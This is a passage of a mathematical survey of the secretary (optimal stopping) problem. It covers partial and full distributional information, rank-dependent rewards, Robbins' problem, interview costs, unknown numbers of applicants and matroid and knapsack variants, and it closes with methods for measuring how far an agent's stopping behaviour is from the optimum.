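An employer may know the shape of the distribution but not its parameters. The simplest example is a uniform distribution with unknown lower and upper endpoints. In 1978 Stewart analysed an employer whose rough prior knowledge of the endpoints is equivalent to having seen k earlier scores. If the best of the first j applicants also beats all k earlier scores, the chance that this applicant is the best of all n applicants is (k + j + 1)/(k + n + 1). As in googol, the scores themselves don't appear in the formula.

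The employer is therefore playing the rank-only version with n + k + 1 applicants, of whom k + 1 have already gone. With n = 20 and k = 3, there are 24 applicants and the best cutoff is 9. Four of those nine have already gone, so the employer turns away the first five of the 20, then takes the next record that is also above the highest earlier score. As n grows, the win rate tends to 1/e for every k, so a fixed amount of prior knowledge loses its value.

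In 1981 Samuels closed the gap that Stewart's result had left for short games. He showed that for every n, the best cutoff rule is minimax over the uniform distributions, meaning that no other rule has a higher win rate on its least favourable uniform distribution. He later wrote that, from this point of view, knowing the distribution is uniform is "no information". The best cutoff rule is also minimax for an employer who knows nothing about the distribution's shape. It wins equally often on every continuous distribution, and a rule that guaranteed a higher win rate on all of them would also guarantee one on the uniform distributions, which Samuels ruled out.

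Other families of distributions are more informative. Petruccelli (1980), in *On a Best Choice Problem with Partial Information*, studied uniform distributions whose length is known to be 1 but whose position is unknown. If the lowest score so far is 3.1 and a new record scores 4.0, the upper endpoint can't be above 4.1, so no later applicant can beat the record by more than 0.1. The best rule accepts a record if the gap between the highest and lowest scores is wide enough, and the required gap shrinks as the end approaches. When the number of applicants still to come, k, is large, the gap has to be at least about 1 − 2.12/k. In long games, this rule wins 43.5% of the time.

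Petruccelli showed that, for normal distributions, the employer loses nothing in the long run by not knowing the mean and variance.

| What the employer knows about the distribution | Best guaranteed win rate in long games |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.8% |
| Uniform, both endpoints unknown | 36.8% |
| Uniform, length known, position unknown | 43.5% |
| Normal, mean and variance unknown | 58.0% |
| The exact distribution | 58.0% |

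The difference comes from what the employer has to estimate. With normal scores, every applicant's score helps to estimate the mean and the spread, which determine how high the top scores are likely to go. With uniform scores, only the lowest and highest scores so far carry information about the endpoints. A new record is itself the highest score, so the employer has no independent scale to judge it against.

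### Samples from the distribution

An employer who has hired before may have old scores, which give some information about the distribution without fully revealing it. Correa, Dütting and colleagues worked out how many old scores an employer needs to beat 1/e, again as a share of the expected maximum. A number that becomes negligible relative to n is not enough. If it were, an employer with no old scores could reject the first few applicants, lose almost nothing, and use their scores instead to beat 1/e, which the same researchers had proved impossible.

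With about n samples, the guarantee improves sharply. A simple rule is to draw n − 1 samples and accept the first applicant who beats them all. Anyone accepted is the best of at least n independent draws, so on average that applicant is worth at least the expected maximum. But the agent often accepts nobody, because it accepts someone only when the best of the 2n − 1 scores belongs to an applicant. This happens with probability n/(2n − 1), so the rule guarantees only slightly more than half of the expected maximum.

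A better rule uses a new threshold for each applicant. It pools the original samples with the applicants already rejected, picks n − 1 scores from the pool at random, and accepts the current applicant if they beat all of them. Each applicant the rule reaches has a 1/n chance of being accepted, because rejecting the earlier ones does not distort the pool. The chance of accepting somebody is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 65.1% for ten applicants and never falls below 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%. The rule guarantees the same share of the expected maximum, and no rule with n samples can guarantee more than 69.3%.

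An employer who knows the distribution exactly can guarantee about 74.5% of the expected maximum. Correa, Dütting and colleagues came arbitrarily close to this guarantee using a number of samples proportional to n², where n is the number of applicants. Rubinstein and colleagues later showed that a number proportional to n is enough.

These percentages are shares of value, so they can't be compared with win rates. *The Secretary Problem with Independent Sampling* (Correa, Cristi and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding results for the chance of getting the best applicant. In its model, each applicant is a sample with probability p. The employer sees all the samples first but can't hire any of them, and wins by hiring the best of the rest.

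Their best rule treats every applicant, sample or not, as arriving at a random time between 0 and 1, with the samples arriving before time p. It uses fixed times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and only accepts an applicant who beats all the earlier non-samples. Between t₁ and t₂, the applicant must also beat every sample. Between t₂ and t₃, one sample may be better, between t₃ and t₄ two may be, and so on.

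The best list of times is the same for every p, so t₁ must be 1/e, because with no samples the rule has to reduce to the 1/e rule. An employer who has seen more than about 37% of the field as samples can therefore accept the first applicant if that applicant beats them all. The guaranteed win rate rises from 36.8% with no samples to about 58% as p approaches 1, and no other rule guarantees a higher rate for any p.

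Samples also help when an adversary controls the order of the applicants, where an employer without samples can't guarantee a win rate above 1/n. The best rule sets a fixed threshold at the kth best sample, where k is 1/(1 − p) rounded down, and accepts the first applicant above it. Its guaranteed win rate is k × pᵏ × (1 − p). This is 25% when half the applicants are samples and 34.9% when nine-tenths are, and it approaches 1/e as p approaches 1.

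The same model describes an agent, human or artificial, that learns one distribution of scores by playing repeatedly. In the second game, the agent has already seen as many scores as it is about to see, so p is roughly 1/2. In the third game p is roughly 2/3, and in the tenth it is roughly 9/10.

### A known distribution

An employer who knows the distribution of scores can judge the first applicant without comparing them to others. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect Gilbert and Mosteller's solution, as long as it is continuous, because the employer can convert each score into the share of the distribution below it. The converted scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a converted score of 0.9 means the applicant is better than 90% of all possible applicants.

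The best rule has a score threshold for each number of applicants still to come, and it accepts a record that reaches the current threshold. Each threshold is the score x at which accepting and rejecting a record are equally good.

When one applicant remains, an agent that accepts a record score of x wins if the last applicant scores lower, which has probability x. If it rejects the record, it wins with probability 1 − x, so the two choices are equally good at x = 0.5.

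With two applicants to come, accepting wins with probability x². After rejecting x, the employer should take the next applicant who beats it, because the threshold will have fallen by then. If exactly one of the two remaining applicants beats x, the employer gets the best. If both do, the employer takes the first of them, who is the better one half the time. The threshold therefore satisfies

x² = 2x(1 − x) + ½(1 − x)²

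This simplifies to 5x² − 2x − 1 = 0, and the solution is x = 0.690.

With three to come, accepting wins with probability x³. If the employer rejects x, one, two or all three of the remaining applicants may beat it, and the first of them is the best with probability 1, ½ or ⅓:

x³ = 3x²(1 − x) + ½ × 3x(1 − x)² + ⅓(1 − x)³

This simplifies to 17x³ − 6x² − 3x − 2 = 0, and x = 0.776.

The same reasoning works for any number k of applicants still to come. Gnedin and Miretskiy's *Winning Rate in the Full-Information Best Choice Problem* gives the general equation: the threshold x is the value at which the terms (x⁻ʲ − 1)/j, for j from 1 to k, add up to 1. With no applicants to come, the employer accepts any record. The threshold is 0.878 with six to come and 0.945 with fourteen. For large k it is close to 1 − 0.804/k, so the expected number of remaining applicants above the threshold is about 0.8.

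Suppose the first of seven applicants scores 0.95. This is above the threshold of 0.878, so the employer accepts, and wins if the other six all score lower. The probability of that is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. In the rank-only version, the employer would have to turn this applicant away.

The table compares the best win rates in the two versions. The known-distribution figures for finite games are from Goldstein and colleagues.

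| Applicants | Ranks only | Known distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 41.4% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 39.9% | 60.9% |
| 15 | 38.9% | 59.9% |
| Limit | 36.8% | 58.0% |

Knowing the distribution raises the chance of hiring the best applicant by about 21 percentage points in all but the shortest games. Much of this gain comes from early applicants, because in a long game an employer who sees only ranks never hires anyone from the first 37% of the queue. Gnedin and Miretskiy calculated that, with n applicants, an employer who knows the distribution has about a 0.55/n chance of winning at each position near the start of the queue and about 0.45/n near the end. With 100 applicants, this employer hires the best one at the first interview in about one game in 180.

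A much simpler rule keeps most of this advantage. *Prophets, Secretaries, and Maximizing the Probability of Choosing the Best* (2019) proves that using one fixed threshold for every applicant wins 51.7% of long games. The best threshold is one that about 1.5 applicants exceed on average. The employer takes the first applicant above the threshold, and if K applicants exceed it, that applicant is the best with probability 1/K.

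The 58% limit also depends on every applicant's score coming from the same distribution. *A sharp lower bound for choosing the maximum of an independent sequence* (2015) considers an employer who knows a separate distribution for each position in the queue. In the worst case, this employer does no better in long games than one who sees only ranks. Suppose the applicant in position j scores j with probability 1/n, and otherwise scores lower than everyone before them. A high score then shows only that the applicant is the best so far. The employer must try to stop on the last of a series of rare, independent events, as in Bruss's odds algorithm, and again wins with probability about 1/e. Nuti showed in 2022 that the employer can still reach 58% if applicants with different distributions arrive in random order.

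### Which optimum to test against

An agent that wins 50% of its games with 15 applicants and visible scores is 11 percentage points above the rank-only optimum. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only agents that see nothing but ranks. The agent has probably learned something about the distribution of scores, but it is still 10 points below the optimum for an agent that knows the distribution. Networks trained on scores, networks trained on ranks, and algorithms that receive forecasts of uncertain quality therefore need different benchmarks.

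A 50% win rate is also weak evidence that the agent has learned the falling thresholds. With 15 applicants, an agent that uses a fixed threshold at the 90th percentile wins 53% of games. The scores the agent accepts at each position would show whether its threshold is fixed or falling.

Experimenters can test whether an agent relies on the distribution by applying a different increasing function to each game's scores, so that a typical score is 40 in one game and 9,000 in the next. The ranks stay the same, so an agent with a cutoff rule makes the same choices, while an agent that has learned score thresholds loses its advantage. In 1975, Corbin and colleagues similarly varied the range of values between games to stop volunteers from learning it. Early acceptances can also suggest that an agent is using the distribution. With 15 applicants, an agent that knows the distribution accepts the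 first one whenever the score is above 0.945, which happens in 5.5% of games, while an agent following the best cutoff rule never does.

When the score distribution stays fixed across games and the agent starts out knowing nothing about it, the benchmark win rate should rise during the experiment. In the first game with 15 applicants, no agent can guarantee a win rate above 38.9%. As scores from earlier games accumulate, the optimum rises towards 59.9%, so a steady win rate of 45% would be very good at the start of a session and poor by the end.

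## How changes in the reward or the rules move the optimum

With 100 applicants, the cutoff rule that wins most often rejects the first 37 and then accepts the next record, which wins 37% of games. An agent that rejects only the first nine wins about 22%. But if the reward is the value of the accepted applicant, a cutoff of 9 beats every other cutoff, and a cutoff of 37 does badly.

### A reward equal to the applicant's value

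In the version Neil Bearden analysed in 2006, the applicants' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the employer learns only whether each applicant is the best so far. An employer who reaches the last applicant has to accept them.

A record in position t is worth t/(t + 1) on average, since that is the average of the highest of t uniform draws. An employer with cutoff r is still looking when applicant t arrives with probability r/(t − 1), and this applicant is a record with probability 1/t. Position t therefore adds r/((t − 1)(t + 1)) to the average reward. The employer reaches the last applicant with probability r/(n − 1), and that applicant is worth 1/2 on average. When these terms are added up, most of them cancel:

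average value = 1 − 1/(2(r + 1)) − r/(2n)

As r grows, the loss from setting the standard on too few applicants shrinks, but the loss from rejecting the best applicant and ending up with whoever is last grows. The sum of the two losses is smallest when (r + 1)² = n, so the employer should start accepting records at about position √n. With 100 applicants, that is position 10, compared with position 38 when only the best counts. With 10,000, it is position 100, compared with about 3,680.

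| Cutoff with 100 applicants | Win rate | Average value | Average final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22.1% | 0.905 | 9.6 |
| 37 | 37.1% | 0.802 | 20.0 |

The best of nine applicants already has an average value of 0.9, so a longer sample can't raise the standard by much. It also raises the chance of ending up with the last applicant, which lowers the reward by about half a point. Under the all-or-nothing reward, ending up with the last applicant is no worse than any other failure to pick the best, so a long sample is less risky.

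The square-root rule is optimal only because Bearden's employer can't tell a second-best applicant from a bad one. An employer who sees full relative ranks can accept the second or third best so far near the end, instead of risking having to take the last applicant. With uniform values, an applicant who ranks a-th among all n is worth 1 − a/(n + 1) on average, so this employer should minimise the average final rank. With 100 applicants, doing so gives an average value above 0.96.

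An employer who sees the applicants' values should accept anyone worth more than the expected result of going on, even if that applicant is not the best so far. With one applicant to come, going on is worth 0.5. With two to come, the next applicant is above 0.5 half the time and then averages 0.75, so going on is worth 0.625. With three to come, it is worth 0.695. This employer is less demanding than one who wants only the single best, for whom the thresholds were 0.5, 0.690 and 0.776. *Low-dimensional optimal stopping with rank-dependent loss* (Gnedin and Carreira, 2026) describes the long-game limit, in which the threshold is the value that about two of the remaining applicants are expected to exceed. When only the best counts, that expected number is about 0.8.

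### A reward that depends on rank

*Algorithms for Robbins' Problem using Markov Decision Processes* (Brice, Bruss and colleagues, 2026) arranges the four classical secretary problems in a two-by-two grid. The employer sees either the applicants' ranks or their values, and wants either to hire the best applicant or to get the lowest average final rank (where 1 is best). Mathematicians have solved three of the four problems.

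In 1964, Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and Samuels solved the average-rank problem for an employer who sees only ranks. Their method uses the fact that an applicant who ranks j-th among the first k of n applicants has an average final rank of j(n + 1)/(k + 1). With five applicants, an employer who has rejected the first four must take the fifth, whose average rank is 3.

In position 4, the best applicant so far has an average final rank of 1.2 and the second best 2.4. Both are better than the average of 3 from going on, so the employer accepts either. Going on from position 3 therefore gives an average final rank of 2.4. In position 3, the best so far averages 1.5 and the second best averages 3, so the employer accepts only the best so far. Going on from position 2 then gives an average of 2.1. The best so far in position 2 averages 2.0, which is slightly better, so the employer accepts.

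This rule achieves an average rank of 2.05 and a win rate of 40%, compared with 2.2 and 43.3% for the cutoff of 2 that is best for winning. An experimenter could recognise it because it accepts a record in position 2 and the second best so far in position 4, which the best-choice rule never does.

As the number of applicants grows, the best achievable average rank approaches 3.87. An applicant who is the best so far at fraction x of the queue has an average final rank of 1/x, so the employer should start accepting such applicants when 1/x falls to 3.87, after about 26% of the queue. From 45% onwards the second best so far is also acceptable, from 56% the third best, and so on.

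Rewards between these extremes also make the rule less strict. If choosing either of the two best applicants counts as a win, the best rule for an employer who sees only ranks is to reject the first 35%, then accept any applicant who is the best so far, and after two-thirds of the queue also accept one who is second best so far. This rule wins 57.4% of long games. In *On optimal stopping problems with full information and rank-dependent reward*, Goldenshluger and Malinovsky (2026) report a win rate of 80.1% for 1,000 applicants whose values come from a known distribution. A test that gives a language model partial credit for a near-best choice changes the optimum in the same way. But if only the second best applicant counts, the best win rate with ranks alone falls to about 25%.

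The unsolved problem in the grid is Robbins' problem, in which the employer sees values from a known distribution and tries to minimise the average rank of the candidate hired. Herbert Robbins, who died in 2001, presented it at a 1990 conference as a problem he wanted to see solved in his lifetime. *Mathematical Intuition, Deep Learning, and Robbins' Problem* (Bruss, 2024) gives bounds of 1.908 and 2.327 for the limit that the lowest achievable average rank approaches as the number of candidates grows.

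The upper figure comes from rules that ignore the values of earlier applicants. One simple rule of this kind accepts any applicant in the top fraction c/(k + c) of the distribution when k applicants are still to come. With c = 1.947, the applicant it selects has an average rank of 2.332 in long games.

Such a rule can't be optimal for a given number of applicants, because an accepted applicant's expected rank depends on the earlier values. If an applicant just clears the threshold but five rejected applicants were slightly better, accepting this one gives a rank of 6 at best, so continuing may be better. If the rejected applicants were all much worse, the same value could give a rank of 1. The best rule in Robbins' problem therefore depends on the whole list of earlier values, which grows with every interview, whereas an employer who only cares about hiring the best applicant needs to remember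 just the highest value so far.

In October 2026 Goldenshluger and Malinovsky gave a recursion that defines the optimal rule for any number of applicants, but running it for seven applicants took about four hours on a desktop computer. Under the optimal rule, the expected rank of the chosen applicant, where 1 is the best, is approximately 1.57 with five applicants and 1.79 with ten. If the rule can use only ranks, the best expected rank with five applicants is 2.05.

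Brice and colleagues handled 100 applicants by using coarser approximations, and found that remembering the two or three best earlier values was nearly enough. Goldenshluger and Malinovsky tried a similar shortcut and got poor results. The numerical approximation probably caused those results, since extra memory can't make the best available rule worse.

Researchers disagree about whether the history still matters in the limit. Bruss treats this as open, while Gnedin and Carreira cite a 2007 proof by Gnedin that it does. Brice and colleagues say that proof applies to a related continuous-time problem. The limiting value was still unknown in November 2026, and Gnedin and Carreira don't expect a closed formula for it. An agent that provably averaged 2.2 in arbitrarily long games would improve on the best known rule.

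### Interview costs and recall

A cost for each interview makes the employer stop earlier. Suppose hiring the best applicant pays 1 and each interview costs c. The chances of reaching each applicant beyond the cutoff add up to n times the win rate P(n,r), so the average number of interviews is r + n × P(n,r). The average reward after costs is

(1 − cn) × P(n,r) − cr

With 20 applicants and no costs, the best cutoff is 7. A cost of 0.01 per interview lowers it to 6, and a cost of 0.02 lowers it to 4. In long games, the best fraction to reject is e^(−1/(1 − g)), where g is the cost of interviewing everybody. This fraction is 1/e when g is 0 and approaches zero as g approaches 1. An agent that stops early may therefore be responding sensibly to a cost that the experimenter left out. Psychologists have considered this as one explanation for why people choose early.

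The chance to recall a rejected applicant has the opposite effect. Suppose an employer who reaches the end without hiring anyone can return to the best applicant, who is still available with probability q. The employer can then win even after rejecting the best applicant at the start, which raises the win rate by q × r/n. In long games, the best fraction to reject at the start becomes e^(−(1 − q)), which is also the win rate. If half of all rejected applicants would still accept, the employer should reject about 61% of applicants first and will win about 61% of the time. With 20 applicants and the same q, the best cutoff moves from 7 to 12. If q = 1, the employer should interview everyone.

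### An unknown number of applicants

An employer who doesn't know n can't use a cutoff of n/e. One approach is to assume a probability for each possible n, but the best rule may then accept a record at one position and refuse one at the next. Suppose there are either 5 or 100 applicants, with equal probability. A record in position 5 is worth accepting, because that applicant may well be the last. If a sixth applicant arrives, there must be 100, so the employer should refuse records until position 38. Bruss (2020), in *On the 1/e-strategy for the best-choice problem under no information*, recalls a 1982 theorem by Abdel-Hamid and colleagues that the best possible win rate can be arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the distribution of n.

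Bruss had found a better approach in 1984, based on time instead of the number of applicants seen. Each applicant arrives at a random time, independently of the others, and the employer knows how arrival times are distributed but not how many applicants will come. The employer waits until the time by which a fraction 1/e of applicants should have arrived, then accepts the next record. Someone with ten weeks to find a flat, who expects listings at a steady rate, would look for about 3.7 weeks before being willing to commit.

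This is the 1/e law. The rule wins with probability at least 1/e for every number of applicants from one upwards, and no rule can guarantee more. It accepts nobody with probability exactly 1/e, because that happens when the best applicant arrives during the waiting period. For n applicants and a waiting time x, as a fraction of the whole period, the win rate is

(1 − x)ⁿ/n + x × [(1 − x) + (1 − x)²/2 + … + (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)]

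With x = 1/e, the chance of hiring the best applicant is 37.2% for five applicants and 36.8% for ten. An employer who knew n could reach 43.3% and 39.9%, so not knowing n lowers the chance only slightly, and the difference approaches zero as n grows.

A guarantee that nobody can improve doesn't make the rule optimal in every situation. Bruss discussed the question with the mathematician Larry Shepp in 1983, and it stayed open until Bruss and Rogers (2020), in *Answer to an open question concerning the 1/e-strategy for best choice*, proved that the rule is not optimal for an employer with no information about n. One weakness is easy to see. If nobody arrives during the waiting period, the first arrival is automatically a record, and the rule accepts them with nobody to compare them to. In 2021 Gnedin pointed out that waiting for the second record in this case wins more often whenever there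 are more than two applicants. (With only one applicant, of course, there is no second record.)

### Several choices under a constraint

Many employers hire more than one person, and only some combinations are allowed. The competitive ratio then compares the average total value of the people hired with the value of the best allowed set.

The best-studied limits are matroids. These are the constraints under which an employer who could see everyone at once would get the most valuable allowed set by choosing greedily, which means going down the list from the best and taking everyone who still fits. A firm that can hire at most two engineers and one accountant faces a matroid constraint, as does a planner choosing links for a network that must not contain a closed loop.

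Babaioff, Immorlica and Kleinberg conjectured in 2007 that an algorithm could guarantee some fixed share of the optimum for every matroid. In the strong version, this share is 1/e, the same as for a single hire. For more than a decade, the best known guarantee for all matroids shrank as the number of possible hires grew, though extremely slowly. Both versions were settled in September 2026.

Singla's (2026) *The Matroid Secretary Conjecture is True* gives the first proof, with a guaranteed competitive ratio of a quarter. The algorithm rejects about half of the applicants and uses them as a sample. It can't simply accept each later applicant who belongs to the best allowed set made from the sample and that applicant, because the applicants accepted this way may not form an allowed set together.

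Singla's algorithm therefore keeps a reference group, and considers a newcomer only if adding them wouldn't change which of the applicants it has already processed are in the best set. In a matroid, adding one applicant pushes at most one other out of the best set. A member of the true best set is left out of the sample with probability 1/2. The algorithm then processes them before the one applicant they might push out with probability at least 1/2, and multiplying the two probabilities gives the quarter. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the algorithm's earlier decisions don't bias the second probability.

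Two teams then independently reached 1/e for linear matroids, a large class that includes both examples above (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026, *On the Strong Matroid Secretary Conjecture and Beyond*; Bérczi, Dughmi and colleagues, 2026, *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids*). *Settling the Matroid Secretary Problem* (Huang, 2026) proved the same guarantee for every matroid.

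Like the 1/e law, Huang's algorithm rejects everyone who arrives before time 1/e. Afterwards, it considers only applicants who would join the best allowed set so far, and accepts each with a probability chosen so that every member of the final best set is hired with probability 1/e. Both Singla and Huang found their algorithms while working with ChatGPT Astra.

No rule can guarantee a larger share for every matroid, because the limit of a single hire is itself a matroid constraint. Some matroids can be much easier. For example, an employer with many identical posts can get close to the full value of the best set.

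The problem is harder under a knapsack constraint, where each item has a value and a size, and the total size of the chosen items must not exceed a fixed capacity. In July 2026 two teams independently proved that no algorithm can guarantee 1/e in this setting. *Knapsack Secretary is not 1/e-Competitive* (Garbea, Patel and Pountourakis, 2026) shows that no algorithm can guarantee more than 0.36437, which is just below 1/e. *The Knapsack Secretary Problem is Strictly Harder Than the Secretary Problem* (Balkanski, Chatzitheodorou and colleagues, 2026) proves a slightly weaker bound.

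Both proofs use small items of equal value and an unknown number of large ones. A large item is worth far more than all the small items together, but it fills the whole knapsack, so accepting even one small item leaves no room for it. If there are no large items, an algorithm must start taking small ones by the time 63% of the items have appeared to get 1/e of the best possible value.

Now suppose the algorithm follows the 1/e law for large items and switches to small ones 63% of the way through if it has seen no large item. With many large items, it gets the best one about 37% of the time. With exactly one, it succeeds only if that item arrives between 37% and 63% of the way through, which happens 26% of the time. Accepting some early large items would help when there is only one but hurt when there are several. The two proofs show that no compromise reaches 1/e for every number of large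 items. Seeing the exact values doesn't help, because the large items' values are so far apart that only their order matters.

The best known algorithm for the general knapsack problem, also from Balkanski and colleagues, guarantees 0.178, so the best possible guarantee is between 0.178 and 0.36437.

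## How to measure an agent's distance from the optimum

An agent that rejects the first quarter of a long queue and then accepts the next record wins 34.7% of its games, and so does an agent that rejects the first half. Both are only about two percentage points below the best possible win rate of 36.8%. Win rate alone is therefore a poor guide to what an agent is doing, and an experimenter learns much more from when it stops and which records it turns down.

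### How flat the peak is

In a long game, the win rate of a rule that rejects a fraction x of the applicants is x ln(1/x). Close to its peak, this curve is nearly a parabola:

win rate ≈ 1/e − 1.36 × (x − 1/e)²

The loss in success probability grows with the square of the error in the cutoff. A cutoff 5 percentage points too early or too late lowers the probability of success by about a third of a percentage point, and one 10 points off lowers it by about 1.4. The loss is also small in short games. With 20 applicants, the best cutoff is 7, and every cutoff from 5 to 9 comes within two percentage points of the optimal success probability.

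It takes a lot of games to detect gaps this small. The result of a single game, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has a standard deviation of about 0.48, so the average over N games has a standard error of 0.48/√N. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap with a test at the 5% level, the experimenter needs the gap to be about 2.8 standard errors. For a gap of 0.0213, that means

N ≈ (2.8 × 0.48 / 0.0213)² ≈ 4,000 games

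Comparing two agents with each other takes about 8,000 games each, more than comparing one agent with a known optimum, because both win rates are uncertain. Giving both agents the same queues reduces the number of games needed. The 1/e rule and a rule that rejects the first half of each queue both win or both lose in about 80% of games, so about 3,500 shared queues are enough to separate them.

Some researchers divide an agent's win rate by the optimal win rate, as in *Progressive stopping heuristics that excel in individual and competitive sequential search* (Rapoport, Seale and Spiliopoulos, 2022). On this scale, rejecting the first quarter or the first half of the candidates scores 0.94. The ratio makes games of different lengths easier to compare, but it is as noisy as the win rate.

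### When the rule stops, and how it loses

In long games, the 1/e rule wins 36.8% of the time. It loses another 36.8% of the time because it has already rejected the best applicant, and the remaining 26.4% because it stops on a record that a later applicant beats.

| Share rejected first | Wins | Best was among those rejected | Stops too soon | Mean stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34.7% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 59.7% of the queue |
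| 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 34.7% | 50.0% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

The first and last rules have the same win rate, but they differ greatly in how often they lose by stopping before the highest value rather than after it. Goldstein and colleagues sorted their players' losses in the same way.

The mean stopping point in the last column is the average number of interviews, r + n × P(n,r), which also determined the effect of interview costs. For the 1/e rule, both terms are close to n/e, so the mean is about 2n/e, or 74% of the queue. The median is also about 2n/e, because the chance that the rule is still looking after t applicants is r/t, which falls to one half when t reaches 2r. Demers (2018), in *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems*, points out that, by this formula, the cutoff that wins most often also leads to the most interviews after the cutoff, on average.

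An early choice is a mistake only if it comes before the cutoff or the applicant isn't a record. A choice at 50% can be optimal even though the optimal rule stops at 74% on average, because the rule accepts the first record after its cutoff, wherever that record appears. The chance that it stops at applicant k is r/(k(k − 1)), which is highest immediately after the cutoff. With 100 applicants, the rule is most likely to accept someone at position 38. About a quarter of its games are over by position 49, and half end before the mean, 2n/e.

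The mean stopping point over about 30 games, however, is enough to distinguish the 1/e rule from either of the other two rules in the table. Distinguishing them by wins takes thousands of games. The experimenter has to say how to count games in which the agent never finds an acceptable record. The 74% figure includes them as stops at the end of the queue, and leaving them out lowers the optimal rule's mean to 58%.

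An agent can have nearly the same mean stopping point as the optimal rule without following that rule. For example, an agent that always accepts the 74th of 100 applicants does this, but it wins only 1% of its games.

### Scoring each decision

A more precise measure scores each decision at a record by how much it lowers the probability of winning. With 20 applicants, accepting a record in position 5 wins with probability 0.25, while continuing wins with probability 0.384 if the agent plays optimally from there. Accepting therefore lowers the probability of winning by 0.134, whether or not this applicant turns out to be the best. A simple count of wins would treat the same bad decision as a success a quarter of the time.

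The amount by which a mistake reduces the probability of choosing the best applicant varies greatly with position. Accepting a record in position 7 reduces it by 0.034, and rejecting one in position 8 reduces it by 0.018, so mistakes next to the cutoff hardly matter. Rejecting a record in position 15 reduces it by 0.528. Accepting an applicant who is not a record loses the entire probability of success from continuing, which is 0.384 early in the queue.

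The losses from an agent's mistakes add up exactly to its shortfall in win rate. For example, an agent with a cutoff of 4 in the 20-applicant game makes mistakes in positions 5, 6 and 7, where it accepts records that it should reject.

| Position | Share of games in which it accepts here | Cost of accepting | Contribution to the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 0.134 | 0.027 |
| 6 | 13.3% | 0.084 | 0.011 |
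| 7 | 9.5% | 0.034 | 0.003 |

The contributions sum to 0.041, which matches the 4.1-point gap between the agent's win rate of 34.3% and the optimum of 38.4%. This method works for any stopping rule because it calculates the loss from each mistake assuming perfect play afterwards and counts any later mistakes separately. It also shows how much each position contributes to the shortfall. For this agent, about two-thirds comes from position 5.

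Luck affects this measure much less than it affects wins and losses. For an agent that rejects the first half of a long queue, the shortfall per game averages 0.021 with a standard deviation of about 0.046, while the standard deviation of wins and losses is ten times larger. The experimenter can therefore estimate the shortfall with the same precision from about a hundredth as many games.

An agent that tends to accept early rarely reaches the later positions, so its games provide little evidence of what it would do there. If the agent doesn't learn during the test, such as a network with fixed weights, the experimenter can get round this by constructing queues in which a record appears late. Such queues might mislead an agent that is still learning.

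When agents see values, each value can be compared with the optimal threshold at that point. Goldstein and colleagues plotted how often players stopped against how far the value, as a percentile, was above or below the threshold. A perfect player who knows the distribution never stops below the threshold and always stops above it, so the plot is a step. A player who is unsure of the distribution produces a gentler slope. A player whose standards are too low stops too often below the threshold, and one whose standards are too high continues too often above it.

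### Simple rules that come close

A near-optimal win rate is also weak evidence that an agent uses a cutoff, because at least one quite different rule does almost as well. Seale and Rapoport proposed three simple rules in their experiments with people, and *Analysis of heuristic solutions to the best choice problem* (2003) compared all three with the optimal policy. One of them is the cutoff rule. Qiao and Beling (2013), in *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model*, define the other two in much this way:

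- The record-counting rule lets a fixed number of records go by and accepts the next one, however early or late it comes.
- The gap rule accepts the first record that follows a long enough run of applicants who were not records.

Suppose that 20 applicants arrive and the records are in positions 1, 5, 6 and 9. A cutoff rule that rejects the first seven applicants accepts the one in position 9. A record-counting rule that lets two records pass accepts the one in position 6. A gap rule that requires three non-records in a row before accepting a record accepts the one in position 5, since positions 2, 3 and 4 are not records.

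Those happen to be the best settings of the three rules for 20 applicants. Exact calculation gives these win rates, if an agent that reaches the last applicant has to take them:

| Rule | Best setting with 20 applicants | Win rate | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | Reject 7 | 38.4% | 100% |
| Gap | Wait for 3 non-records in a row | 36.4% | 95% |
| Record-counting | Let 2 records pass | 27.7% | 72% |

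The gap rule does well because records become rarer as the queue goes on. A long gap since the last record suggests that the search is well advanced, so the agent can judge its position without counting from the start. The number of records is a much less reliable guide to position, since some queues have produced four records by position 6 and others only one by position 15. With 100 applicants, the best record-counting rule wins 21.3% of games, compared with 37.1% for the best cutoff.

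Rapoport and colleagues likewise report that two of the three rules do "extremely well" where the optimal policy has a single cutoff. All three do much worse when the second-best applicant also counts as a win, because the optimal policy's standard then loosens in stages. For rewards like this, they recommend a rule that accepts an applicant in position i if their rank so far is no worse than c × i/(n + 1 − i), where c is a constant. With 20 applicants and c = 2, the rule accepts the applicant in position 10 only if they are the best so far, but accepts the applicant in position 14 if they are in the top four so far. The best choice of c gives at least 96% of the optimum in all four variants they tested.

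In *Heuristic Solutions for the Best Secretary Problem*, Seong (2025) simulated eight rules, most of them variations on the cutoff. Each rule played 10,000 games for every combination of five lengths, from 50 to 1,000 applicants, and three distributions of values. The rules use only ranks, so the distribution can't affect their win rates when the values are independent. The three sets of results are therefore repeats of one experiment, and pooling them gives 150,000 games per rule.

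| Rule | Win rate, all lengths | Mean stopping point, 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal cutoff | 37.0% | 75.1 |
| Bruss's odds algorithm | 36.8% | 75.0 |
| Cutoff where one more record is expected | 36.9% | 74.0 |
| Cutoff that moves with the number of records so far | 36.9% | 69.9 |
| Majority vote of the other seven rules | 36.9% | 75.2 |
| Cutoff with occasional earlier acceptances | 36.7% | 70.5 |
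| Odds-based cutoff, with exact cutoffs near the end | 36.6% | 75.2 |
| Cutoff that phases in gradually | 36.5% | 78.6 |

(The optimal cutoff of 37 should stop at 74.1 on average. The simulated 75.1 fits a cutoff of 38, which wins almost as often.)

The pooled win rates have a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, so only the last two rules are clearly below the optimum, and by half a point at most. The rule that moves its cutoff according to the records so far can't beat a fixed cutoff, because past records carry no information about later ones. But it stops about five applicants sooner with almost the same win rate, which could be useful if interviews were expensive.

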